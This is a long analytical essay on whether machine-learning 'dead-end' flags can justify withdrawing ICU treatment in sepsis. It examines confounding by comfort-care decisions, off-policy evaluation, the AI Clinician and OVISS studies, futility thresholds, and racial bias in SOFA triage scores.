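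Shawn Eagle, who led the study, says in UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) that patients who recover well often do not start following commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, while US doctors often withdraw treatment within the first three days. If he is right on both points, doctors sometimes stop treatment before the signs of recovery they need to see could appear. Eagle also warns that a widely used prognostic model for head injury was built for research on groups and cannot identify which individuals will recover.

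### How far this carries over to sepsis

The brain studies support the critics' general point that some patients whose doctors stopped treatment would probably have lived. The number of such patients with sepsis is unknown.

Patients with severe sepsis are probably less likely than comatose patients to have lived if treatment had continued. Many comatose patients have a steady heartbeat and could live for weeks on a ventilator, so turning it off clearly determines when they die. A patient with sepsis whose blood pressure keeps falling on the highest doses of vasopressor may die the same afternoon whether or not doctors stop treatment, so stopping may change little beyond the hour of death.

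Doctors treating coma can use the signs in the European guideline, which researchers have tested in places where treatment continued. But those signs concern the brain, and none of these studies offers doctors treating sepsis a comparable list for failing kidneys, lungs and circulation. Lagebrant and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors stopped treatment because several organs had failed, and these cases are the most like sepsis.

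The Pittsburgh cohort comes closer. Of its 1,431 uncertain cases, 564 were deaths from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, half of them within 15 hours of the first arrest. Elmer and colleagues included these patients because doctors might have held back a treatment, such as dialysis or a machine to support the heart, without recording the decision. The experts disagreed about these patients as often as they did about those who died after treatment was withdrawn because of brain damage. This suggests that organ failure does not make the outlook obvious, but the evidence comes from cardiac arrest patients, most of whom did not have an infection as their main problem.

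The calculation that gave 26% to 86% also applies to a sepsis flag. In the 36-country study by Martin-Loeches and colleagues, about 80% of deaths among patients admitted with sepsis followed a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. Suppose a flag marks 100 patients with sepsis, all of them die, and their deaths follow the same pattern. The flag appears to have been right every time, but if nothing is assumed about the 80 patients whose treatment was limited, anywhere from none to 80 of the flags could be false positives. The records aren't enough to determine the true number, but it is surely well below 80, because many limits on treatment make no difference to the outcome. For example, a decision not to attempt resuscitation matters only if the heart stops.

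### Studies that could validate a dead-end flag

No number of deaths can prove that a state was a dead end, because a single survivor would show that it was not. Researchers can at most give flagged patients a real chance to survive and find that none do. A study that scores a flag only against ordinary hospital deaths does not do this, so it cannot validate the flag.

The most convincing study would run the flag without showing it to doctors, in hospitals that seldom limit treatment. Some hospitals still treat cardiac arrest patients this way. *Hyperacute Cytokine Kinetics and Early Interleukin-10 Elevation as Predictors of Neurological Outcome* describes a hospital in Seoul where no comatose patient in the study had treatment withdrawn in 2024 or 2025. Korean law has allowed withdrawal since 2018, but the hospital permits it in these patients only for organ donation. *A machine learning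 framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* describes a prediction model trained on a similar Korean cohort, in which patients died despite full treatment. Researchers would need to find or build a comparable cohort for sepsis.

Even these cohorts need checking. *Explainable machine learning for neurological outcome prediction in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest survivors* reports withdrawal in about 2.7% of patients in the Korean registry that Lagebrant and colleagues used. Doctors who never turn off a ventilator may quietly do less for a patient they consider hopeless. Hospitals in poorer countries limit treatment less often, but many may lack treatments that could have saved a flagged patient, so a death there would not show that the patient could not have been saved elsewhere.

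Where withdrawal is common, researchers could agree on a period in which nobody stops treatment because of a prediction, as trials in cardiac arrest already do. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial, does not allow doctors to withdraw treatment because they expect a poor outcome until a doctor who does not know the patient's trial group has made a formal assessment, at 72 hours or later. But it makes an exception if continuing would be unethical because several organs have failed irreversibly. In a sepsis trial, that exception would cover most of the patients in question. Applying it would also mean assuming that the failure is irreversible, which is what the flag is supposed to determine. A sepsis trial could keep the exception for the patients' sake but record those outcomes as unknown, not as correct predictions.

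Researchers could also make better use of existing records. Clive and colleagues trained software that identified patients who died after treatment was withdrawn, with an AUC of 0.992 on held-out patients. It was less reliable when they trained it at one hospital and tested it at the other. The study had ethics approval from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose records were used to train dead-end discovery, so a similar tool might find the withdrawals in those records. Researchers could then report a range for the false positive rate and show how much the rate depends on patients with treatment limits. They could also retrain the flag under several of Schoeffer and colleagues' assumptions and see whether it still marks the same patients.

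A panel of experts could review the flagged patients who died after treatment was withdrawn, as in Pittsburgh, but the experts should see each record only up to the moment of the flag and should not know who died. Mixing in flagged patients who survived would test whether the experts can recognise the survivors.

John Kanter, a neurosurgeon at UPMC, says data show that survival after a head injury can depend on who is on call. If the rota decides which doctor a flagged patient gets, researchers could also compare the patients of doctors who tend to stop treatment early with those of doctors who tend to wait. The comparison would be imperfect, because doctors who wait may also treat patients differently in other ways.

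Few people would accept a study that randomly decided whether to turn off a patient's ventilator. Randomising the length of a time-limited trial of treatment, say to three days or seven, would be easier to defend when the doctors are unsure and the family accepts either length. The software would flag patients at the start without showing the flags to the doctors. If the flags correctly identified dead-end states, the extra four days would save none of the flagged patients.

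## Can the effect of treatment be read from hospital records?

Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence for a dead-end flag has to come from records of treatments that doctors chose for their own reasons. The flag implies that no treatment would help, so it depends on knowing what each treatment does. Records show who received a drug and who died, but a drug can be strongly linked to death without causing it.

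### A helpful drug that looks deadly

The usual culprit is confounding, a false appearance of cause that arises when something unrecorded affects both the treatment chosen and the outcome. Suppose a vasopressor saves lives and doctors give it mainly to their sickest patients. With invented numbers:

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
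| Sicker | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| All patients | 500 | 205 (41%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups, yet software with no measure of severity would find that it doubles the risk. If the records include severity, the software can compare patients who were equally ill, and the error disappears. But *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) warns that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every factor like severity, so someone who knows the disease has to judge that.

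Software can also lose information that the records do contain, because it condenses each patient's history into a state. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a sepsis treatment policy from them. They repeated the sorting on the same patients four times, from different random starting points. The new policies matched the first policy's treatment only 26% of the time, and with 200 groups the agreement fell to 14%.

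The researchers also noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the policies recommended an option that doctors had hardly ever tried. A doctor could mistake that advice for a finding that treatment was futile, when it came from a lack of evidence about minimal treatment.

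### When doctors change the goal of treatment

Severity is a problem for any study of treatment. End-of-life care adds another confounder, the decision to move a patient to comfort care. This decision affects both the treatment and the outcome, and it is often missing from the data used to train the software.

Imagine 100 patients whose records look alike at noon, all on a high dose of vasopressor:

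- Doctors continue the drug for 60 of them, and 30 die.
- For another 30, the families agree to comfort care. Staff stop the drug and remove the ventilator, and all 30 die.
- The last 10 look better to their nurses, so doctors stop the drug, and one dies.

In records of only doses and deaths, 31 of the 40 patients whose vasopressor was stopped died (78%), compared with half of those who stayed on it. Software trained on these records would warn a doctor against stopping the drug in an improving patient, although only one in 10 improving patients died after stopping it. Some of the 30 comfort-care patients may well have died because they needed the drug. But the software would also attribute any deaths caused by removing the ventilator to stopping the drug, because ventilator removal is not among the treatments it considers.

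Leaving these patients out can cause the opposite error. The developers of the AI Clinician, the best-known sepsis system of this kind, excluded patients whose treatment appeared to have been withdrawn, because their doctors were no longer trying to keep them alive. The developers had to infer withdrawal from the data, so they excluded anyone who had received a vasopressor, was off it when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours.

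If the 31 patients who died in the example did so within that period, the rule would remove all of them, including the one whose doctors had stopped the drug because she looked better. The nine remaining patients all survived, so the estimated risk of death after stopping the drug would fall from 78% to zero, although the true figure for improving patients was 10%. A rule based on recorded comfort-care orders would avoid this, because it would not depend on whether the patient died.

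### The AI Clinician and its critics

In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, which estimates values with neural networks, to look for better sepsis treatment. The AI Clinician (2018) learned from about 17,000 admissions to the Boston hospital. It sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its developers tested it on about 79,000 admissions to 128 other ICUs. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, and patients whose doses matched its advice had the lowest mortality.

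Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that a result like this last one could be meaningless. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a learned policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agreed. They got the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses that doctors gave, so the gap was nearly the same as the dose the patient received. The curve mostly showed that sicker patients get more of the drug and die more often. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.

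In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) still treat low mortality near the recommended dose as proof that their model is valid, despite the criticism of this argument. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more careful and compared their tube-feeding system with a random policy. Patients whose feeding departed from the system's advice died more often, but those whose feeding departed from the random policy did not. This rules out the problem with the 2018 curves, but not confounding. A patient whose gut is failing may be unable to take the recommended feed and may also be more likely to die.

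In 2019 Jeter and three colleagues published a detailed critique of the AI Clinician. They found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that scoring the no-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They denied that this affected their own policy, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their reply shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold drugs. But they also conceded that the score can depend on which patients remain in the comparison, and other policies could still benefit from a favourable selection.

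Komorowski and colleagues also reported that when their model simulated the doctors' own policy, it predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against the actual 22.5%. This is a good check that the model reproduces what happened, but it provides little evidence about what would have happened under different treatment.

Another exchange concerned one patient whose mean blood pressure stayed around 50, well below the usual target of 65, for more than 10 hours while doctors barely raised the vasopressor dose. Jeter and colleagues used the case to criticise the doses their own version of the system suggested. Komorowski and colleagues answered that external factors probably explained the doctors' behaviour and that the patient perhaps should not have been in the data. A decision to limit treatment would fit that behaviour, though they did not suggest this in their reply.

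Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept that might have learned some wrong decisions. They had also written *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (January 2019) with Gottesman and others. The guidelines advise researchers to check with clinicians that the data include whatever guides their decisions, to consider only treatments that doctors have used, and to report how many patients an evaluation is actually based on. The longer 2018 paper gives the reasoning behind this advice.

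### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Estimating how patients would fare under a new policy from records of an old one is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients who happened to receive what the new policy recommends. A patient's weight is the product, over all her treatment decisions, of

(chance that the new policy gives this treatment) / (chance that doctors gave it).

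If doctors gave a certain dose to a quarter of similar patients and the new policy always gives it, each patient who received the dose counts as four, and the others count as zero. After 13 such decisions, a patient who matched every time would count as 4¹³, or about 67 million. Few patients match that often. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients with an average of 13 decisions each. If doctors agreed with the new policy at a fixed rate, the number of patients still matching would be:

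| Agreement at each decision | After 3 decisions | After 6 decisions | After 13 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 482 | 60 | Fewer than 1 |
| 70% | 1,322 | 454 | 37 |
| 90% | 2,810 | 2,049 | 980 |

In the real data, an average of 25 patients received the treatment the learned policy recommended at every decision. Their stays included only 3.7 decisions on average, so they were not typical patients. Even a policy of always giving the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

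The resulting estimates were useless or misleading. Simple reweighting gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Dividing by the total weight brought the values back into range but introduced bias, and in one such test never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. Another method is to model how patients respond and calculate the value from the model. Gottesman and colleagues' model gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although 50 on their scale already meant that nobody died.

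*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a version of this problem that matters especially for futility. Suppose a policy stops treating every critically ill patient. Doctors rarely do that, so nearly all the critically ill patients who died under treatment get a weight close to zero, and the policy looks excellent. But if the data include patients whose families decided to end treatment, their deaths will make the policy look terrible. If the developers have removed those patients, it will look excellent again. Neither result would show what the treatment does. The researchers decided not to use this kind of evaluation.

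Using patient records to evaluate an AI's treatment recommendations remains standard, however. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with clinicians, uses held-out records to estimate whether its AI's recommendations were better than the original treatment.

### The vasopressin study

The most ambitious study so far considers only when to start one drug, vasopressin, in patients with septic shock. These patients usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first, and doctors disagree about when to add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a system on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested it on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

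The system would have recommended vasopressin for 87% of the outside patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37). After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors acted as the system advised (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

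This is much better evidence than the AI Clinician had, because it concerns a single yes-or-no decision and uses hourly data from several hospital systems. But the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight, and neither choice should matter much. Among the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the system recommended it, only 14% got it in the recommended hour.

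Comfort care could produce this kind of benefit even if the timing of vasopressin made no difference. A doctor who expects to stop treatment in the afternoon will not add a second vasopressor that morning. The system recommends vasopressin for most patients, so when the patient dies, her death counts as one that followed treatment against its advice. Kalimouttou and colleagues do not mention comfort-care decisions or other treatment limits in their article, though they acknowledge that their data do not include the source of infection or when doctors controlled it.

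The researchers have a partial answer, because the result was similar among patients for whom the system recommended vasopressin and who received it. Few of these patients should already have been on their way to comfort care when the drug was started. The researchers also ran two tests that should have found no effect, and neither found a significant one, but the tests were not very precise. In one, the researchers checked whether following the advice affected the chance of dying in an odd rather than an even time block. The odds ratio was 1.17, almost as far from 1 as the main result.

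Randomised trials had given less reason for optimism. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes the largest, VASST, in which 778 patients received norepinephrine with or without vasopressin. Overall survival was no better with vasopressin. Among less severe cases, 35.8% of patients given vasopressin died within 90 days, compared with 46.1% of those given norepinephrine alone. This fits the idea of starting vasopressin early, but a subgroup result is weak evidence when the trial found no overall benefit.

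*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, calls for caution because the OVISS benefit is larger than the trials suggest. It cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The results conflict less than they seem to, because when deaths are this common, the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.90, which is inside that interval. The trials also mostly tested whether to give vasopressin, while OVISS examined when to give it.

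A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho should help to settle the matter. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial (VASSPR) says that each hospital switches between two strategies at randomly assigned times. One strategy recommends vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the second recommends it at 0.4. A patient's group therefore does not depend on how hopeless a doctor thinks her case is or on whether she is moved to comfort care. The trial is expected to finish in December 2027, according to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah. Because VASSPR compares two fixed thresholds, even a clear result would not show that the OVISS system chooses well for individual patients. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS team plans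 to try its model in real clinical settings.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Researchers can't measure a factor that is missing from their data, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value, the smallest strength that could explain away a result if the hidden factor were linked equally strongly to the treatment and to the outcome. For a relative risk RR above 1, the formula is

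E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Acting against the system's advice was associated with a relative risk of death of about 1 / 0.90 = 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor could explain the whole result if it made death 1.46 times as likely and was 1.46 times as common among patients treated against the advice. In an intensive-care unit, a failing organ or an untreated abscess can raise the risk of death by much more than that.

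Decisions to give only comfort care could easily account for the entire benefit. In the US study of 136,236 admissions, patients receiving only comfort care within 24 hours died 1.87 times as often as their severity scores predicted. Suppose the same ratio applied here. These decisions would then explain the entire benefit if they had been made for 10% of the patients treated as OVISS advised and 24% of the others. Nobody has published the real percentages for these patients, but the hospitals could probably find them in their own records.

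Evaluating a series of decisions needs more elaborate methods. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) sets a limit, Γ, on how much a hidden factor can change the odds of a treatment between patients with the same record. It calculates the best and worst results a policy could have within that limit. The method was tested on policies with and without antibiotics in a simulation of sepsis, where the true Γ was 5. It could distinguish the policies with the limit set as high as 5.6, while a cruder method failed above 1.75.

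That impressive improvement depends on the assumption that hidden factors matter mainly at one decision. A move to comfort care affects every dose that follows, and its effect on the odds is enormous. If doctors stop the vasopressor in 95% of comfort-care patients and 5% of others with the same record, the odds of stopping differ by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361. A limit loose enough to allow for that difference would probably rule out any useful conclusion, so the data have to include the decision to move to comfort care.

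Allowing for hidden confounding at every step can also lower a policy's estimated value. In another sepsis simulation, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) estimated a policy's value at 0.53 with no hidden confounding, 0.52 when the allowed strength of confounding was 2, and 0.34 when it was 4. A policy that looks better than usual care assuming no hidden confounding might look worse when the allowed strength is 4.

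### Sedation, rewards and simulated patients

Papers from 2026 have better data and methods but still face the same problem. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) used 47,144 ICU stays to train two policies for dosing painkillers and sedatives. One was trained only to reduce pain, and the other to reduce pain and prevent death up to 30 days after discharge. Patients whose treatment resembled the first policy died slightly more often (a correlation of 0.12), and those whose treatment resembled the second died less often (−0.32).

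Romero-Hernández and Camara conclude that software should account for later survival. That is sensible, but comfort care could also explain the correlations. Dying patients often receive generous doses of opioids and sedatives to keep them free of pain. Software rewarded only for pain relief could learn to copy this care, and adding a penalty for death could teach it to avoid such care, even if the drugs killed nobody. The researchers say they had no provably accurate way to estimate what other doses would have done, so they relied on agreement with doctors, the kind of comparison that Gottesman and colleagues had criticised.

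In *medR*, language models write several candidate reward functions, and the software selects among them. The paper acknowledges that nobody can verify a clinical reward by trying it on patients. It reports scores 60% to 77% above clinicians' on three tasks, but calculates them by reweighting old records, so the scores have the weaknesses of that method.

Simulated patients avoid the shortage of matching records, because researchers can test any policy on them from start to finish. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds such patients from the Boston data. It lets the time between treatments vary, whereas earlier simulators updated every patient at fixed intervals. Each patient's model combines a simplified equation for the body's responses with a neural network trained on that patient's record. The simulator is good for comparing learning methods under identical conditions, but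 it can't show what a drug the patient never received would have done. The patient's record doesn't contain that information, so the simulated effect rests on an assumption in the equation.

### Does avoiding a treatment need less evidence?

Fatemi and colleagues could reply that much of this criticism applies to the search for the best treatment, which they gave up. They are probably right that identifying treatments to avoid takes less data, because it doesn't require finding the rare patients whose doctors happened to follow an entire new policy.

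But more data does not reduce confounding. If the first table had a thousand times as many patients, the helpful drug would look just as deadly, and the software would report this wrong result with more confidence.

A large enough harm can still be convincing. Take the earlier example of 36 deaths among 40 patients given a large dose of fluid, and suppose that half of similar patients died without it. The relative risk is 1.8, and the E-value is 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 3. A comfort-care decision is an unlikely explanation, since it leads doctors to give less fluid. Severity could explain the extra deaths if the records measured it badly. In the first table, sicker patients were four times as common among those who got the drug and died at least six times as often, and both ratios are above 3. An E-value for each common dose that dead-end discovery flags would show doctors which warnings to take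 most seriously.

Declaring every treatment hopeless is harder. Suppose 200 patients in the same state could each receive one of 25 doses. 180 of them received one of five common doses, the other 20 each received a different rare dose, and all 200 died. Unless confounding explains the deaths, the records are strong evidence against the common doses. But if one of the rare doses would save half of such patients, the only patient who received it still had a 50% chance of dying.

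Confounding can also make both high and low doses look deadly. The sickest patients get high doses, and the patients on the lowest doses include some whose doctors have moved to comfort care. Dead-end discovery judges a state by the median of its 25 treatments, so these two errors together could push a patient towards a flag even if neither could alone.

The AI Clinician's developers reduced the problem of rare treatments by leaving out those that doctors had seldom used. Even so, in 237 of its 750 patient states, doctors had given the recommended treatment no more than 5% of the time. A system that flags dead ends cannot safely leave out rare treatments, because one of them might work.

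## How certain must a flag be before it counts against treatment?

Even if a hospital's records showed exactly what each treatment does, a flag would sometimes be wrong. Someone would have to decide how many wrong flags are acceptable before doctors could count a flag as a reason to stop treatment. Published error rates are a poor guide because they understate the number of wrong flags.

### From error rates to patients

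In the 2021 sepsis test, 32.6% of the patients who died had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Fatemi and colleagues tested their method on 2,660 survivors but only 282 patients who died, so about 13 survivors and 92 patients who died had such a flag. Roughly one in eight of these flagged patients lived.

| Red flag | Flagged patients who died | Flagged survivors | Share who lived |
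|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting over 8 hours | 92 | 13 | 12% |
| 48 hours before the end of the record | 5 | 3 or 4 | About 40% |
| 24 hours before | 26 | 2 or 3 | 7–10% |
| 4 hours before | 60 | 7 to 9 | 10–13% |

The last three rows are estimates, because the paper's appendix gives percentages of the patients whose records go back far enough but not the number of those patients. The percentages for patients who died fit totals of 185 at 48 hours, 246 at 24 hours and 273 at four hours. The survivor counts are calculated as if the same share of survivors as of patients who died had long enough records. If the first row also leaves out patients with short records, the number of deaths could be 84 instead of 92, but the share who lived would still be about one in eight.

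Fatemi and colleagues describe the 2.7% of dying patients flagged at 48 hours as having entered "unavoidable dead-end trajectories". That 2.7% is five people, and three or four other patients with the same flag survived.

At least 24 of the patients who died after a long red flag no longer had one by four hours before the end of their record. A patient cannot leave a true dead end, so the method was wrong about these patients either when it raised the flag or when it removed it.

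The true share of false positives could be higher than one in eight, because some of the 92 might have lived if doctors had continued treatment. It could also be lower, because the study defined survival loosely.

The share of flagged patients who would live also depends on how many patients die overall. About one in ten died in this test. With the same two percentages, 4% of flagged patients would live in a unit where a quarter of patients die, and 23% would live in a unit where one in 20 dies. A hospital with healthier patients would therefore get more wrong flags for every correct one, even if the software worked equally well there.

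Two older programs had similar trouble. Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues (1992), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, used daily organ-failure scores to predict death among 1,155 patients. Atkinson and colleagues (1994), in *Identification of Futility in Intensive-Care*, made daily predictions for 3,600 patients. Both programs had a specificity of 99.8%, meaning they wrongly predicted death for only 0.2% of survivors. Even so, six of the 137 patients whom the 1994 program expected to die survived. Two of them died later, and four were alive with a good quality of life. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that if the program were used to stop treatment, about one flagged patient in 20 would die who would otherwise have survived.

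### What 100 deaths in a row can show

Schneiderman's rule lets doctors call a treatment futile after 100 failures in a row. If each patient has a chance p of surviving, the probability that n patients in a row die is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 3% chance of survival, 100 deaths in a row would happen about 5% of the time, which is the usual cutoff for ruling out a survival rate. So after 100 deaths in a row, the true survival rate could still be nearly 3%.

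| True survival rate | Chance that 100 patients in a row die | Deaths in a row needed to rule this rate out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 3% | 4.8% | 99 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

A treatment that saves one patient in 100 would count as futile under the 100-case test more than a third of the time. To show that survival is below 1%, researchers need about 300 patients with no survivors.

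The patients must also have received full treatment, and this condition is hard to meet. Truog cites *Prognosis-based Futility Guidelines* (Teno, Murphy and colleagues, 1994), in which all but one of 115 patients with almost no predicted chance of survival died within six months. But doctors had withdrawn a ventilator from 35 of them, and 92 died without an attempt at resuscitation. Even if all 115 had received full treatment, one survivor would be compatible with a true survival rate of about 4%.

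For sepsis, researchers would need some 1,500 flagged deaths to find 300 without a limit on treatment, if about 80% of the deaths follow such a limit, as in the 36-country study. Long-lasting red flags appeared in about 3.6% of the 2021 test patients, so collecting that many would take around 42,000 patients with sepsis, more than twice the 2021 cohort. The 300 might also differ from the others, since doctors may not limit treatment for the patients who look strongest.

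Software weakens the 100-case rule in another way, because it can search through many groups of patients. Among 1,000 groups of 100 patients, where every patient has a 3% chance of survival, about 48 groups would have no survivors by chance. A program that picked out those groups would seem to have found 48 kinds of hopeless patient. Researchers would have to check each finding on new patients.

The same caution applies to rules reported to be perfectly accurate. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* (Karam, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews rules for stopping blood transfusions in badly injured patients. One set, called STOP, includes criteria such as very low blood pressure with a very high lactate level on arrival. Every patient who met the criteria died, which the review reports as a positive predictive value of 100%. The strength of this evidence depends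 on how many patients met each criterion. If 20 did, the true survival rate could be as high as 14%.

Kent, Paulus and colleagues conclude in *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* (2020) that futility models fall far short of even the 100-case standard in almost every area of medicine.

### Why ranking patients is not enough

If 20 patients need ten ventilators, a hospital only has to know which ten are most likely to survive, because the number of ventilators sets the cut-off. Kent and colleagues point out that ranking is usually enough for this purpose, and the AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. When a ventilator is available and doctors must decide whether one patient's chance is too small to justify using it, her rank does not help, because someone ranks last even in a unit where everyone will recover.

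The AUC also gives little information about the few patients a model ranks as most at risk. Suppose a model ranks 10,000 fully treated patients, of whom 1,000 die. In one version of the model, the 100 patients ranked most at risk all die, while in another, ten of them live. The AUCs of the two versions can differ by only about 0.01, yet stopping treatment for those 100 patients would cause no extra deaths in the first version and ten in the second. The AUC that Killian and colleagues report for DistDeD summarises its performance over 100 threshold settings, but a hospital would have to choose one.

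A decision to stop treatment needs good calibration among the patients with the lowest estimates. Checking this takes more patients than the 100-case rule suggests, because a real group will usually include a few survivors. If the true survival rate is 0.5%, researchers would typically need more than 1,000 fully treated patients to show that it is below 1%.

They would also have to keep checking the flag's accuracy as treatment changes. Jacobs and colleagues suspected that three of their program's false predictions of death followed a change in the unit's antibiotic policy. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Kent and colleagues warned that treatment was improving so fast that predictions of futility based on data only a few months old were suspect. If better antibiotics raise a patient's chance of survival from 1% to 4%, a flag based on the old figure could lead doctors to stop treatment that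 would have saved her. An error of three percentage points would hardly matter for a patient with a 40% chance.

### The pandemic triage scores

In 2020, US states and hospitals had to plan for running out of ventilators and intensive-care beds. Their plans replaced first come, first served with priority for the patients most likely to survive, and the SOFA score was commonly used to estimate their chances. In the widely copied Pennsylvania and New York plans, patients scoring 12 or more had the lowest priority. Maryland's plan set that cut-off at 15.

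Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, applied the plans to 111,885 pre-pandemic intensive-care admissions at 118 US hospitals. Half of the patients with a score of 12 or more left hospital alive, as did about a third of those with 15 or more.

The SOFA score did no better with Covid-19. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* found that a patient's age alone was a better predictor of death. Many plans treated a score of 6 or more as a sign of poor prospects, but only 33% of the Covid-19 patients with such a score died.

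The errors also differed by race. Black patients had slightly better odds of survival than White patients with the same score in the same hospital. To make the odds equal, Miller and colleagues had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by two points. By that measure, 379 of the 669 admissions of Black patients in Pennsylvania's lowest group (57%) should not have been placed there. In a severe shortage, with beds only for the top group, the plan would have wrongly excluded Black patients in 2,601 of 16,688 admissions.

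Those figures depend heavily on comparing patients within hospitals. Without that adjustment, 47.7% of Black patients and 50.1% of White patients in the lowest group died, a difference that could be due to chance. In the next group up, Black patients died slightly more often. But a hospital would choose among its own patients, so the comparison within hospitals is the relevant one. The difference also remained when the researchers included only patients without limits on treatment.

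Part of the cause may be creatinine, a waste product that SOFA uses to measure kidney failure. Black patients have higher average levels than White patients whose kidneys work equally well. That could raise a Black patient's score even when the patient is no more likely to die.

One hospital system's scores suggest what might have happened if the plans had come into force. During a Covid-19 surge, its staff scored 498 intensive-care patients in advance. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* found that the share of Black patients in the lowest-priority group was nearly twice the share of all other patients. This does not by itself prove that the scores were wrong, because the Black patients may have been sicker. To show an error, we would need survival figures like those of Miller and colleagues.

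Triage can justify denying treatment at a much higher chance of survival than futility can. Taking a ventilator from a patient with a 50% chance of survival may save someone with a 90% chance, but it saves no one if nobody else needs the ventilator. If half the patients in a score's worst category survive, using the score for triage might be defensible in a disaster, but using it as evidence of futility would not be.

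Dead-end discovery could repeat SOFA's unequal errors because its 44 measurements include both creatinine and the SOFA score, although it might also learn to correct for them. Nobody has published its error rates by race, and a single rate for all patients would not reveal any difference.

### One in 100, one in 20 or no threshold

Doctors, researchers and the public use very different thresholds:

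- Rules for stopping resuscitation outside hospital commonly define futility as a chance of survival below 1%, according to *Derivation of a clinical decision rule for termination of resuscitation*.
- *Futile Care; Concept Analysis Based on a Hybrid Model* cites a definition that sets the limit at 5%. An injury score for older patients in Karam and colleagues' review uses the same limit.
- *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* found that doctors withdrew life support more often when they put the chance of surviving intensive care below 10%.
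- In the Japanese survey by Kadooka and colleagues, 27% of laypeople and 18% of doctors chose a threshold of 1% or less. About a third of laypeople and two-fifths of doctors named no threshold at all.

A threshold implies a judgement about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. Let L be the harm of stopping treatment for a patient who would have lived, and B the burden of continuing for a patient who dies anyway. If a patient's chance of survival is p, stopping has an expected harm of p × L and continuing has one of (1 − p) × B. Stopping is the lesser harm when

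p < B / (B + L).

A threshold of 1% means that wrongly ending one life is as bad as prolonging 99 deaths. At 5%, it is as bad as prolonging 19. Atkinson and colleagues' program flagged about 22 patients who died for every one who survived, so a hospital could accept its predictions at a 5% threshold but not at 1%.

The case for a 5% threshold is that prolonged dying can be terrible, and that some of the lives saved will be short or severely limited. A patient who dreads weeks on a ventilator more than death might sensibly choose an even higher threshold. Scarcity can also raise the threshold. Karam and colleagues, for example, write about blood, which a hospital may need for the next injured person.

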